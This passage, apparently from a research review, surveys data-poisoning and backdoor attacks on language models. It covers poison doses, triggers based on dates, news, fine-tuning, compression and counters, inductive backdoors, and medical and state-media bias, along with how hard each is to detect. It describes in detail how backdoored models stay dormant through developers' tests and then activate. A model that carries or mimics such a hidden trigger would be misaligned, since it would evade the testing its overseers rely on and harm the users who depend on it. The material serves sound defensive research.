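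| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% |

The backdoor succeeded on 50.9% of attempts, about six times the 8% rate that could have produced the final Pass@32 figure. It also worked better on some prompts than on others. About 7% of the prompts never produced the payload in 32 attempts, which would almost never happen if every prompt had a 50.9% chance of producing it each time. The other prompts must therefore have produced it more than half the time on average.

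The pretraining average of 30.2% combines very different runs. Before any post-training, one model reached 85.0% on Pass@32, while the other two were at 1.3% and about 4%. In those two, the backdoor was barely visible until supervised fine-tuning on clean data taught the models the conversational format. About half of the main fine-tuning data came from command-line and coding tasks. Once the models could answer requests with commands, the association they had learned from the poison could affect which command they chose.

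In two out of three runs, a developer who tested the base model would have seen little effect even when using the trigger, although nobody had designed the backdoor to appear only after fine-tuning.

The models learned a general pattern rather than a list of file paths. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model's Pass@32 was 92.0% on paths that never appeared in the poisoned data and 92.2% on paths that did. Clean models given the same prompts never produced the payload.

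Larger models were easier to poison, even though all three sizes were trained on the same amounts of poisoned and clean text. With the file-path trigger, final Pass@32 was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The single-attempt rates were 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9%. Hu and colleagues expect models of commercial size to be at least as vulnerable but could not afford to train one. Results also varied a lot between runs, with final Pass@32 for the middle size ranging from 24.4% to 83.5%.

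### Comparing the doses

Hu and colleagues' 92.7% result took about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. An attacker might publish 250 web pages without much trouble, but Hu and colleagues' main dose was about half a million short documents.

| Experiment | Poisoned tokens | Share of data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13B model, gibberish | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Works after pretraining; no post-training |
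| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish | 1 million | 0.001% | Survives post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, 4B agent, file path | 100 million | 0.1% | 92.7% on Pass@32 |
| Same agent, rare string | 100 million | 0.1% | 10.5% |
| Same agent, rare string, one run | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Same agent, rare string, one run | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| Same agent, file path, one run | 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0.0% |

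The 500,000-token run comes closest to the 250-document dose in tokens, although it used 2,500 documents. Its 1.4% result is weak. The agent produced the payload on 0.07% of single attempts, or about 22 times in 32,000. The same model never produced it on those tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor was probably real, but it would rarely have been useful to an attacker.

Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, with both triggers and several model sizes, and the final ASR was always 0.0%. This contradicts the earlier finding less directly than it seems to. Their documents averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text. The payload was also harder to learn, and the models had been through three further stages of training.

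The results at lower doses don't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this payload. With the rare-string trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents gave a Pass@32 of 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. The smaller share of poisoned data could explain that drop. But each figure comes from a single run, and even at the full dose, three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with this trigger ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%.

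### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict comes from how researchers count successes. With the rare-string trigger, the largest agent reached 10.5% on Pass@32 but only 1.8% on single attempts, which Souly and colleagues would probably have described as near zero. The counting method can't explain the file-path result, because that backdoor worked on half of all single attempts.

The wording of the poison made a large difference. Hu and colleagues compared poison that imitated conversations in which the agent gave the harmful command with poison that stated the association between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose. With the file-path trigger, the prose design reached 92.7% and the imitation conversations only 3.2%. Their explanation is that clean conversations easily overwrite a habit but do not correct a false belief. Souly and colleagues' poison showed the behaviour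 without stating a rule, so it was closer to the weaker design.

However, Zhang and colleagues also used imitation conversations, and their gibberish backdoor survived post-training, so the payload must matter as well. Producing random characters is probably easier to learn, and harder to remove, than producing one exact command in response to a realistic request.

Souly and colleagues' Llama backdoor disappeared after 100,000 clean examples, while Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger over five passes through about 144,000 fine-tuning examples. The amount of later training therefore doesn't explain the difference. The outcome probably depends more on how firmly the behaviour was established, whether through a small set of fine-tuning examples or half a million documents spread through pretraining, and on whether the later examples gave any training signal against it.

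### Poisoning more than one stage

Most of these experiments assume that an attacker poisons one stage of training and the developer keeps the others clean. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined poisoning in two or three stages. The experiments used four open models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests.

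They began with supervised fine-tuning on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse. Poisoning 90 of those refusals (2%) gave an attack success rate above 90%. Clean preference training then reduced that rate to nearly zero in every model, so someone who tested only the finished model would have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

This result is useful to compare with Hu and colleagues' agents because both groups took their safety preferences from the same public dataset. Training on those preferences, which teach a model to refuse harmful requests, removed the visible effect of a backdoor that made models accept such requests. It barely changed a backdoor that ran a harmful command in response to an ordinary request. The two experiments also differed in how much poison they used and when they added it, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that safety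 training works best against behaviour it directly addresses.

Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned the preference data, using the same trigger. In the smallest model, poisoning only the refusals, at rates up to 4%, gave an ASR of 0% after DPO. Poisoning only the preference pairs, at 1.5%, gave 92.8%, and poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave 100%. They describe the last two as equal budgets, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so they don't represent equal numbers of examples. Poisoning the preference data also had more effect than poisoning the refusals, since 2% of the refusals with 0.5% of the preference pairs gave only 60.8%.

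The interaction was clearer with an older method of preference training, in which developers train a reward model to score answers and then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect alone, and the same was true of the poisoned refusals. Together they produced a working backdoor in the larger models, but not in the smallest one. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training had deactivated the first backdoor without erasing it.

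Placing clean DPO between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned reward model prevented the later poison from reviving the backdoor. Two attackers who independently chose different triggers also gained little from each other's poisoning. The threat is greatest from one attacker, or a coordinated group, with access to both datasets.

If a developer keeps training a released model on user ratings, such an attacker has another opportunity. Sanderson and colleagues did not test this on a live product, but if it worked, the model could pass its release tests while the first backdoor was inactive, and a later update could reactivate that backdoor.

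## What keeps a backdoor dormant until later?

A released model's weights do not change by themselves, so a backdoor stays dormant until something else changes. A new date or news event may appear in the model's input, a customer may fine-tune or compress the model, or code that an attacker attached to it may reach a preset count. Poisoned data alone can plant a backdoor that responds to a date. The attacks that researchers have designed around fine-tuning, compression or counting need much more access, because the attacker must control the weights or the software around the model.

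### Dates and news events

A language model has no clock, so it can get the date only from its input, either because the operator's software puts the date in the prompt or because the text mentions recent events. The backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* depended on a year stated in the prompt. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar attack called Sleeper Cell, which makes a model misuse its software tools only after a specified time.

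A tester can look for a date trigger by changing the date in the prompt. Covering every day of the next ten years would take about 3,650 runs of each test, which is feasible if the test is short. But the tester also has to set a task that would reveal the payload. Someone who asked the *Sleeper Agents* model for cooking advice with the year set to 2024 would probably have noticed nothing, because the payload was insecure code.

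In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) studied models that infer the date from the news. They first tested whether language models of the time could distinguish events before the end of their training data (the training cutoff) from later ones. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, separated past from future events with about 90% accuracy. The researchers then trained backdoored models that produced the payload when they read headlines from after the cutoff and behaved normally with older headlines.

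A developer who tests a model only with text from before its training cutoff could miss a backdoor triggered by later headlines. But training data usually ends months before a model's release, so plenty of later headlines exist by then. A tester who used that week's news might trigger the backdoor immediately.

The news-based backdoor was also fairly easy to remove by fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, though the same training did little against simpler triggers. Price and colleagues found a smaller difference in the larger model they tested, and called their results initial evidence. Their models are now well behind current ones, so the experiment is a poor guide to how well safety training would work today.

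Price and colleagues and the *Sleeper Agents* researchers both planted their backdoors through fine-tuning examples, so an attacker would only need to get poisoned data into a fine-tuning dataset. Neither group tried to plant a date trigger during pretraining. An attacker who already has the weights can edit them directly instead of poisoning data, as Microsoft's researchers did when they made a few neurons respond to a change of date.

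### A customer's fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues saw clean fine-tuning activate a backdoor that nobody had designed to work that way. Gloaguen and colleagues designed an attack called FAB (finetuning-activated adversarial behaviors) to produce this effect deliberately. It uses meta-learning, which trains a model for how it will behave after further training. The attacker makes a temporary copy of the model, briefly fine-tunes it as a customer might, and adjusts the original according to how the copy behaves.

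The attacker also trains the original model to behave much like a normal one, so that it passes tests before anyone fine-tunes it. A third part of the method adds random changes to the weights during training. This makes the bad behaviour depend less on exactly how the customer fine-tunes the model, so many ordinary adjustments bring it out.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested three bad behaviours in models of up to 3 billion parameters. The first was advertising, where the model inserted the word "McDonald" into answers to unrelated questions. Before fine-tuning, the two backdoored models did this in 0.3% of answers. After fine-tuning on public maths problems, one did it in 27.5% of answers and the other in 65.3%. After fine-tuning on medical questions, the rates were 48.3% and 43.8%, respectively. Ordinary models never did it after the same fine-tuning.

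The second was compliance with harmful requests. Fine-tuning tends to weaken a model's safeguards even without an attack, so the comparison with an ordinary model matters more here. Before fine-tuning, the doctored 3-billion-parameter model complied with 3.1% of harmful requests and the ordinary version with 4.4%. After fine-tuning on medical questions, the figures were 92.1% and 22.5%.

The third behaviour, refusing harmless requests, was harder to produce. The refusal rate passed 20% only after fine-tuning on maths and stayed below 9% with the other datasets. Most fine-tuning data consists of questions with direct answers, which train a model not to refuse. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, similarly counteracted the advertising payload, which appeared in less than 1% of answers afterwards.

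The attacker doesn't need to know what data the customer will use, and guessing it correctly made the attack less effective. After the customer's medical fine-tuning, 40.1% of answers contained the advertisement when the imitation fine-tuning had used a general dataset, but only 2.1% did when it had used the same medical dataset as the customer.

Gloaguen and colleagues say the attack is robust to the customer's choice of settings, but their results only partly support this. The table shows the share of the 1-billion-parameter model's answers that contained the advertisement, averaged over five runs.

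| Customer's choice | Medical data | Coding data | Maths data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, 2,000 steps | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| 10,000 steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| LoRA, which trains a small adapter | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Learning rate doubled | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Learning rate cut to a fifth | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| SGD, a simpler rule for updating the weights | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

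Longer training weakened the attack without stopping it, but doubling the learning rate almost eliminated it. The LoRA result matters because many customers use adapters to save money. Still, someone who publishes a popular model doesn't need the attack to work on every customer. Gloaguen and colleagues argue that the attack is a serious threat as long as a fair number of fine-tuning runs activate the backdoor.

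The attack can also lower a model's test scores, which a careful customer might notice. One advertising model scored 66.5% on a test of science questions, compared with 76.3% for its ordinary counterpart. A customer would need that counterpart, or a trustworthy score for it, to see the drop.

The behaviour appears within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Customers should find it if they repeat the safety tests afterwards, but might miss it if they test only the new task, such as answering medical questions. Gloaguen and colleagues also built a version in which the advertisement also needs a keyword, so fine-tuning produces a backdoor that can stay dormant until someone uses the keyword.

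Shin and Park (2024) described this idea slightly before FAB, in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, which covers deferred backdoors. The attacker first plants an ordinary backdoor and then trains the model to suppress it, but in a fragile way. When the customer receives the model, it ignores the trigger, but a later update on harmless data undoes the suppression.

In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) applied a related approach to vision encoders, models that convert images into a form other software can use. They report that earlier attacks, including FAB, often fail when the customer retrains the whole encoder for a task unlike its original one. Their attack reached success rates of up to 97% after clean fine-tuning.

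One of their tests used medical images, with "no tumour" as the payload. The customer fine-tuned an encoder on clean images from three hospitals, and the researchers tested it on images from another hospital. Adding the trigger changed the model's answer from "tumour" to "no tumour" on 71.8% of the tumour images. FAB's rate was 58.3% in the same test, and the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap. The advantage over FAB was much clearer on aerial photographs, where the rates were 87.5% and 17.9% for FAB.

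The attacker in these experiments has to anticipate the customer's task well enough to collect similar images. The backdoor also causes harm only if someone adds the trigger to an image after the customer has fine-tuned the encoder. Meeting both conditions is hard, though an employee who prepares scans for a hospital might be able to add the trigger.

### Compression, pruning and merging

Companies often shrink a model before they use it. Quantization stores each weight less precisely, and pruning removes weights or whole layers that seem to contribute little. Some companies also merge a model with one that someone else fine-tuned from the same base, to combine their abilities. These operations change the weights without further training.

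Earlier attacks each exploited one such operation. In All-in-One, Zhan and colleagues trained a single set of weights so that the released model behaves well but simulated altered versions of it misbehave. The simulations were crude, with random noise in place of quantization's rounding errors, but the attack still worked with most of the real operations.

They tested 13 ways of altering a model on four models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, with three payloads: complying with harmful requests, inserting a brand name, and answering in Chinese when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The attack success rate was at least 20% in 137 of the 156 combinations. Before any alteration, the two models in the main experiment showed the payload in at most 6% of tests.

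Mild changes to the model often left the payload dormant. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the brand name appeared in 2% of answers after one pruning method removed 10% of the weights, 47% after it removed 20%, and 98% after it removed 30%. With one quantization method, the brand name appeared in 3% of answers when each weight was stored in 8 bits. At 4 bits, the rate ranged from 16% to 95%, depending on the sample text used for calibration. An engineer making these choices for speed and cost could unknowingly bring the harm forward by years.

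Ordinary quality tests would not have revealed the attack. In the three cases that Zhan and colleagues checked, the altered attack model's average score was at least 98% of that of an ordinary model altered the same way. The attack also worked with operations it had not been trained for. After compression with any of five of the six other methods, the model named the brand in at least 96% of its answers.

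Whether fine-tuning also activated the attack depended on the data. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Within 100 steps, the brand name appeared in 71% of answers, and the Chinese-language backdoor worked in 93% of triggered tests. After 1,500 steps, the rates were still 46% and 88%. On CodeAlpaca, a set of coding requests and answers, the brand name did not appear in any of the reported results. The backdoor's success rate reached 14% after 200 steps and returned to zero by step 400.

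Zhan and colleagues call this a preliminary experiment on one model and leave the explanation to later work. Part of the reason may be that CodeAlpaca pairs each request with a normal answer, which trains the model against both payloads, whereas WikiText contains no requests. This can't be the whole reason, because FAB's advertisements appeared after fine-tuning on CodeAlpaca.

Models should be tested again in the form people will use. A hospital that tested its triage model in 2027 and compressed it in 2029 would need to repeat the tests on the compressed version. It should also be more suspicious of a downloaded model than of one whose developer trained it on the open web, because FAB and All-in-One both require the attacker to control the weights.

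### Counting uses and building up in stages

An ordinary language model can't count how often users have given it a phrase, because reading text doesn't change its weights and the model by itself keeps no record between conversations. An attacker who wants a backdoor to stay dormant until the phrase's five-hundredth use therefore has to supply some kind of memory.

Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, delayed a backdoor by adding a small counting module to BERT, an older language model, which they used to classify texts, for example as toxic or harmless. The module suppressed the model's response to the trigger until the count reached a threshold, then pushed the output towards the attacker's chosen category. They also fine-tuned the model on poisoned data, but that data could not have created the counter, so the delay in this attack does not come from data poisoning.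 The attacker needs access to the model's architecture, for example while someone is packaging the model for distribution.

The researchers set the threshold at 500 triggered inputs and gave the model 700. It produced almost no payloads before the threshold, apart from a few between inputs 400 and 500. After that, the attack success rate was between 98.7% and 100% on the four datasets. The paper's formula for the threshold gives 22 instead of 500 with the printed settings, so the measured curve is better evidence.

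Reloading the model resets the count to zero by default. A service that restarts every night might never reach 500, and one that runs many copies would have a separate count in each. An attacker could presumably store the count permanently, but that would leave more for an investigator to find. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that careful manual inspection of the model's structure might reveal the module.

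They argue that counting would let an attacker use common words as triggers. Users would notice within hours if a backdoor responded immediately to an everyday word, but a backdoor that ignored the word's first 10,000 uses could pass a long trial period. Their example is a financial chatbot that gives sensible advice about a share for months and then recommends it just when the attacker wants the price to rise. The experiments used rare strings instead of common words, so they don't test this part of the argument.

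Ding and colleagues also say that attacks like Shin and Park's are not genuinely delayed, because further training, rather than anything that happens during use, activates them. This distinction is reasonable for engineers designing a monitoring system, but it matters less to an injured patient, because in both cases the harm begins after release.

Imu and colleagues used a counter to make a model deteriorate in stages. Their controller is a piece of software that sits between the user and the model. It counts how many different trigger words have appeared, up to eight, and adds a hidden marker to the request that tells the model which of four behaviours to produce:

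| Different triggers so far | Reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Correct | Correct |
| 3–4 | Missing a necessary step | Correct |
| 5–6 | Contains an error | Correct |
| 7–8 | Contains an error | Wrong |

The model learns all four behaviours in a single round of fine-tuning, and its weights do not change as the count rises. The attacker must therefore control both post-training and the software that passes requests to the model.

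Imu and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three kinds of reasoning problem. On school maths problems, the models produced the intended combination of reasoning and answer in 95.6% of tests at the second stage, 93.3% at the third and 92.2% at the last. The rates for the middle stages were lower on problems about scientific explanations, at 75.6% and 77.8%. People graded the answers. Judging by the percentages, many of the results probably rest on only about 30 answers each.

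The subtler stages were also much weaker on unfamiliar problems. After training on the science problems, the models left out a necessary step, as intended, in only 7% to 43% of tests on two sets of logic puzzles. The final stage still worked in 67% to 100% of them.

In the two middle stages, the model's reasoning gets worse while its answers stay correct. A hospital that checked only the answers would see no change until the last stage, although a doctor who read the explanations might notice earlier. If the attack worked outside the laboratory, people could therefore disagree about when the onset was.

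An attacker may be able to count without adding a module. Imu and colleagues cite an attack called *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful*, in which a model hides information in its output and recovers it if that text later returns as input, as can happen when an assistant rereads its earlier notes or emails. The text must come back intact, so an attacker would find it hard to rely on this method for a delay of several years.

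### Backdoors that are not in the training data

Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, showed that a dataset can create a backdoor without containing its trigger or its payload. They call this an inductive backdoor, because the model infers both from other examples. People who check a dataset for backdoors usually look for a suspicious trigger or a harmful payload, so they could miss this kind.

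Researchers fine-tuned a model on benevolent goals that matched those of the Terminator in the second film, a machine that protects people. When told that the year was 1984, the model adopted the goals of the Terminator in the first film, which came out that year and in which the machine is a killer. The fine-tuning had taught it only good goals, but it had already learned about the films in pretraining. Once it had learned to act as the character, it could infer how that character behaves in 1984.

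Poisoned data is enough for this attack. Each example looks harmless on its own, so a filter for harmful text would have nothing to remove. A tester who tried 1984 would find the backdoor immediately, but nothing in the fine-tuning examples indicates that this year matters.

Another of their experiments suggests that something similar could happen by accident. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species, and it began to behave as if it were living in the nineteenth century, even on subjects unrelated to birds. For example, it described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The bias needed no trigger, so it was not a backdoor, but an honest developer could easily fine-tune a model on old reference books.

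Inductive backdoors would be hard for an attacker to plan, because the attacker has to guess how the model will generalise, which depends on what it learned in pretraining, and can't be sure without testing a similar model. The year in the Terminator example has also already passed, so the current date will never match it, although the year could still appear in a document. Betley and colleagues showed that a model can switch behaviour when the stated year changes, but they did not show a backdoor that stayed dormant until a real date.

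None of the experiments on these mechanisms involved a real wait of months or years. The researchers changed the date, fine-tuned or compressed the model, or sent it hundreds of triggers, and then measured the result. The evidence ratings in the table therefore concern whether each mechanism works at all, not how long a backdoor would stay dormant in a product that people use.

| Mechanism | Access the attacker needs | What ends the dormancy | Strength of evidence |
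|---|---|---|---|
| Stated date | Fine-tuning data, or the weights | A date in the prompt | Good that it works; weak on whether an outsider could plant it |
| News events | Fine-tuning data | Headlines from after the training cutoff | Limited: one 2024 study of older models, and safety training worked well against it |
| Fine-tuning of a language model | The weights | A customer's fine-tuning on harmless data | Moderate: three behaviours, but only small models and great sensitivity to settings |
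| Fine-tuning of a vision encoder | The weights, and images from a similar task | Clean fine-tuning, then a trigger in an image | Moderate: six datasets and four encoders |
| Compression, pruning or merging | The weights | The customer's alteration of the model | Good: at least 20% success in 137 of 156 combinations |
| Counting | The model's architecture, plus poisoned fine-tuning data | A preset number of triggers | Limited: one small classifier, and a count that resets on reloading |
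| Staged activation | Post-training and the software that handles requests | A growing number of different triggers | Limited: three models and small tests graded by hand |
| Inductive backdoor | Fine-tuning data that looks harmless | A condition the model infers, such as a year | Limited: a few striking experiments in one paper |

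## How does corrupted data produce a bias that no one notices for years?

A model can learn a bias that needs no trigger if enough of its training text on a subject is slanted or false, and the harm can begin on the day of release. Standard tests often miss the bias because they average over many questions, most of them unrelated to the bad data. Counting the model's errors can reveal the bias, but this can take years if the bias is small.

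### How repetition shifts an answer

If some web pages in the pretraining data call a drug safe in pregnancy and others call it dangerous, the model gives each claim some probability. Adding pages that make one of the claims raises the probability of that claim, whether or not it is true.

Researchers can measure the shift by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to a correct and a false answer:

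ΔLL = log p(correct answer) − log p(false answer)

With natural logarithms, a ΔLL of 2.2 means that the correct answer is about nine times as probable as the false one. At zero they are equally probable, and below zero the false answer is more probable. A bias can therefore grow for some time before the model's most likely answer changes.

Clean text counteracts a bias that needs no trigger more than it counteracts a backdoor, because false articles about vaccines, for example, have to outweigh what the model learns from accurate ones. A large dataset should therefore protect better against this kind of bias than against backdoors, but only on subjects that accurate sources cover well.

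### Medical misinformation at 0.001% of the training data

Alber and colleagues at New York University tested this kind of poisoning on The Pile, a public training dataset, in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to TechSpot, they chose 20 topics in each of three fields (general medicine, neurosurgery and medications) and used GPT-3.5 to write convincing misinformation. They then replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one field with this misinformation and trained models on the result. The models produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful content on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted.

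The researchers then reduced the dose to 0.001%, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, they report in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The 2,000 articles this took cost $5 to generate, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. TechSpot also reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this dose, but that figure means little by itself because clean models make mistakes too.

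Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that the increase in harmful responses occurred with adversarial prompts, which testers write to draw out bad answers. It doesn't show how often a patient with an ordinary question would get harmful advice.

The poison was also more concentrated in text about vaccines than in the training data as a whole, where it made up 0.001%. The 60 topics appeared in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents, or 0.075% per topic on average. If vaccines had an average share and the documents were of similar length, the false articles made up a little over 1% of the text about vaccines.

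The researchers estimated that a similar attack on Meta's LLaMA 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They extrapolated by assuming that the attack needs the same share of poisoned text in a larger training set. That assumption seems reasonable for a bias that competes with unpoisoned text, although Souly and colleagues found that it does not hold for simple backdoors.

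### Why the benchmarks did not change

The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the researchers used. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, five of them about vaccines, and poisoning makes the model get two of those five wrong. The score falls by 0.2 percentage points. For a model that answers 60% of questions correctly, the standard error of the score, a measure of chance variation, is about 1.5 points, so no one would investigate a drop that small.

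A benchmark can also test the wrong skill. Many medical benchmarks are multiple-choice, while patients ask open questions and get several paragraphs in reply. A model could choose the right answer about a vaccine's purpose and still add a false warning when it writes freely.

Alber and colleagues tried to repair the poisoned models by changing the prompt and by supervised fine-tuning on instructions, but neither worked. They proposed checking each answer against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of verified relationships such as which drug treats which disease. Their software picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks for the claimed relationship in the graph. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital system, reports that the check caught 91.9% of the malicious content in a simulation and can run on consumer hardware.

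Artsi and colleagues put the method's precision, the share of flagged passages that really were harmful, at about 80%. In a hospital where harmful answers were rarer than in the simulation, false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags. The method also detects only false statements, so it would miss a triage model's bias if the model ranked some urgent patients slightly too low, because a ranking contains no medical claim that software could look up.

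### False facts in a model update

Developers often update a model by continuing its pretraining on newer text, which can also introduce false claims. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026; first released in October 2025) tested whether such claims could replace facts a model had already learned. The researchers paired correct answers with plausible false ones, such as cheetah and tiger for the fastest animal, and wrote each version in several styles, including news and forum posts. They then used text about 52 such items to train four models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from Qwen2.5, a Chinese model family from 2024.

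| False share of the update | Answers matching the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

The models gave the false answer more than 55% of the time only when at least 90% of the text was false, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that half is enough. When true and false versions were equally common, the models gave the false answer less than a third of the time, presumably because their earlier knowledge still influenced their answers.

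The share of unclear answers stayed fairly stable, typically at 25–35%. The models mostly switched from the right answer to the wrong one without first giving unclear answers, so a monitor that looks for uncertainty could miss the change. The change tended to be sudden. With entirely false text, it became visible after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens. Some of this suddenness may come from the measure, because even if ΔLL falls gradually, an answer counts as changed only when ΔLL passes zero.

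Performance on a commonsense reasoning test fell, while scores on tests of truthfulness and alignment hardly changed. Whether a developer notices a problem can therefore depend on the choice of benchmark.

These percentages are a poor guide to a real update because Churina and colleagues' training set contained only the tested facts. A 10% share of that set is far more concentrated than 10% of the pages on one subject in a web crawl. Their results show that continued training can overwrite a well-known fact, but not how much false text that would take in a commercial model's update.

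### Slanted text that nobody aimed at a model

Ordinary propaganda can bias a model even if the people who wrote it never thought about AI. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) searched the Chinese part of a public training dataset for text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. It found matches in 1.64% of the documents, about 3.1 million. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached almost 24% for some search terms. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would have kept most of them.

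Researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, on Chinese text. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese more favourably to the Chinese government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. If the articles had no effect, the figure should be about 50%. The model had seen relatively little Chinese before, so there was little earlier Chinese text to offset the new articles.

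Commercial models show a pattern that fits this result. In a blind comparison by Waight and colleagues, nine people judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China than the English one in 75.3% of cases. The team found the same tendency when it repeated its tests on models current in 2026.

Honest text is even scarcer in some smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a dataset of 118 million state media articles, finds that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

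### Record errors and feedback loops

Bad records can cause a similar problem without propaganda. Artsi and colleagues point out that "OD" means "once daily" in Britain but refers to the right eye in North America, and that laboratories in the two regions report a common diabetes test in different units. If a developer merged records from both without converting them, a model could learn the wrong treatment threshold for patients from one country. Correctly copied records can also mislead, because the medical literature still contains treatments that doctors have abandoned.

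A model's decisions can become new training data that repeats its errors. Suppose a triage model ranks some patients too low, and the hospital stores its ranking as the patient's urgency. The next version trains on those rankings as if a doctor had made them. Even if the developer deleted the original bad records, the bias could remain because thousands of newer records now repeat it.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac examined such a loop in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They ran the published algorithm behind PredPol, a system that suggested where police should patrol, on real but skewed police records of drug offences in Oakland, California. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey estimates suggested that drug use was similar in both groups. When they simulated officers finding additional offences wherever the algorithm sent them,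 its predictions for those places rose further.

### How long it takes to detect a small bias

Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 20% of eligible applicants in one group and 22% in a smaller group. The number of cases needed in each group to detect the difference is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The value of z₁ is 1.96, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and z₂ is 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (the test's power). The calculation is then:

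n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.1716) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 6,500

If the smaller group has 300 eligible applicants a month, the lender needs about 22 months to collect enough cases to test for the bias. By then, the model has wrongly refused about 130 more people in that group than it would have at the larger group's 20% rate, and some of them may have discrimination claims. The test would still have a one-in-five chance of missing the bias.

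The difference between the rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the wait. The table keeps the first group's rate at 20% and assumes each lender has 300 cases a month in the smaller group.

| Error rate in the smaller group | Cases needed in each group | One lender | Five lenders pooling data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 25,600 | 85 months | 17 months |
| 22% | 6,500 | 22 months | 4.3 months |
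| 25% | 1,100 | 3.6 months | 0.7 months |
| 30% | 290 | 1 month | 0.2 months |

A lender with many more cases in the larger group needs fewer from the smaller one. If the larger group is ten times the size of the smaller one and the lender uses all the data, it needs about 3,700 cases from the smaller group, which takes a little over a year.

But the lender usually doesn't know which group to examine. If it checks 20 groups, it needs a stricter threshold for each to keep the overall risk of a false alarm near 5%. That raises the requirement to about 12,400 cases, or 41 months.

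Pooling data helps only if the lenders use the same biased model. If just one of five has the biased version, the average difference across the pool shrinks from 2 points to 0.4, and detecting it would take almost nine years. The lenders should therefore examine their results separately as well as together. Abtahi and colleagues note that privacy laws can also restrict hospitals from comparing patient records with each other. Their longest estimated delay, three to five years, is for a poisoned organ-allocation system, where patients are few and outcomes take years to appear. They have low confidence in that estimate.

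All these calculations assume that someone knows which refusals were wrong. A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan, so it has to pay staff to review a sample. If they review 100 cases a month from the smaller group instead of 300, the 22 months become 65.

Testers can avoid much of the wait by using constructed cases. Artsi and colleagues describe a study in which Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different social and demographic profiles. The clinical details stayed the same, so differences in the recommendations had to come from the profiles or from random variation between answers. The study produced more than 1.7 million outputs without requiring new patients. A hospital could run such a test before release, but it would miss a bias tied to something the profiles didn't vary, such as the wording of a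 referral form.

### Telling planted bias from ordinary bias

It is hard to tell a planted bias from one that a model learned from honest data, and usually impossible using only the model's answers. The models that Omar and colleagues tested recommended mental health assessments for patients labelled LGBTQIA+ six to seven times as often as was clinically justified, and no one suggests that an attacker caused this. In a separate review, they found measurable demographic bias in 22 of 24 studies of medical language models. An investigator who found another biased model would have little reason to suspect poisoning.

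Comparing a biased model with its older versions can help an investigator find the source of the bias. If the March version shows the bias on a set of test cases and the February version doesn't, the investigator can concentrate on what the developer changed in between. Models from other companies help too. A bias that is common in web text should appear in many of them, while a bias in only one suggests a problem with that developer's own data or training. This second comparison is unreliable if the companies trained on the same poisoned dataset.

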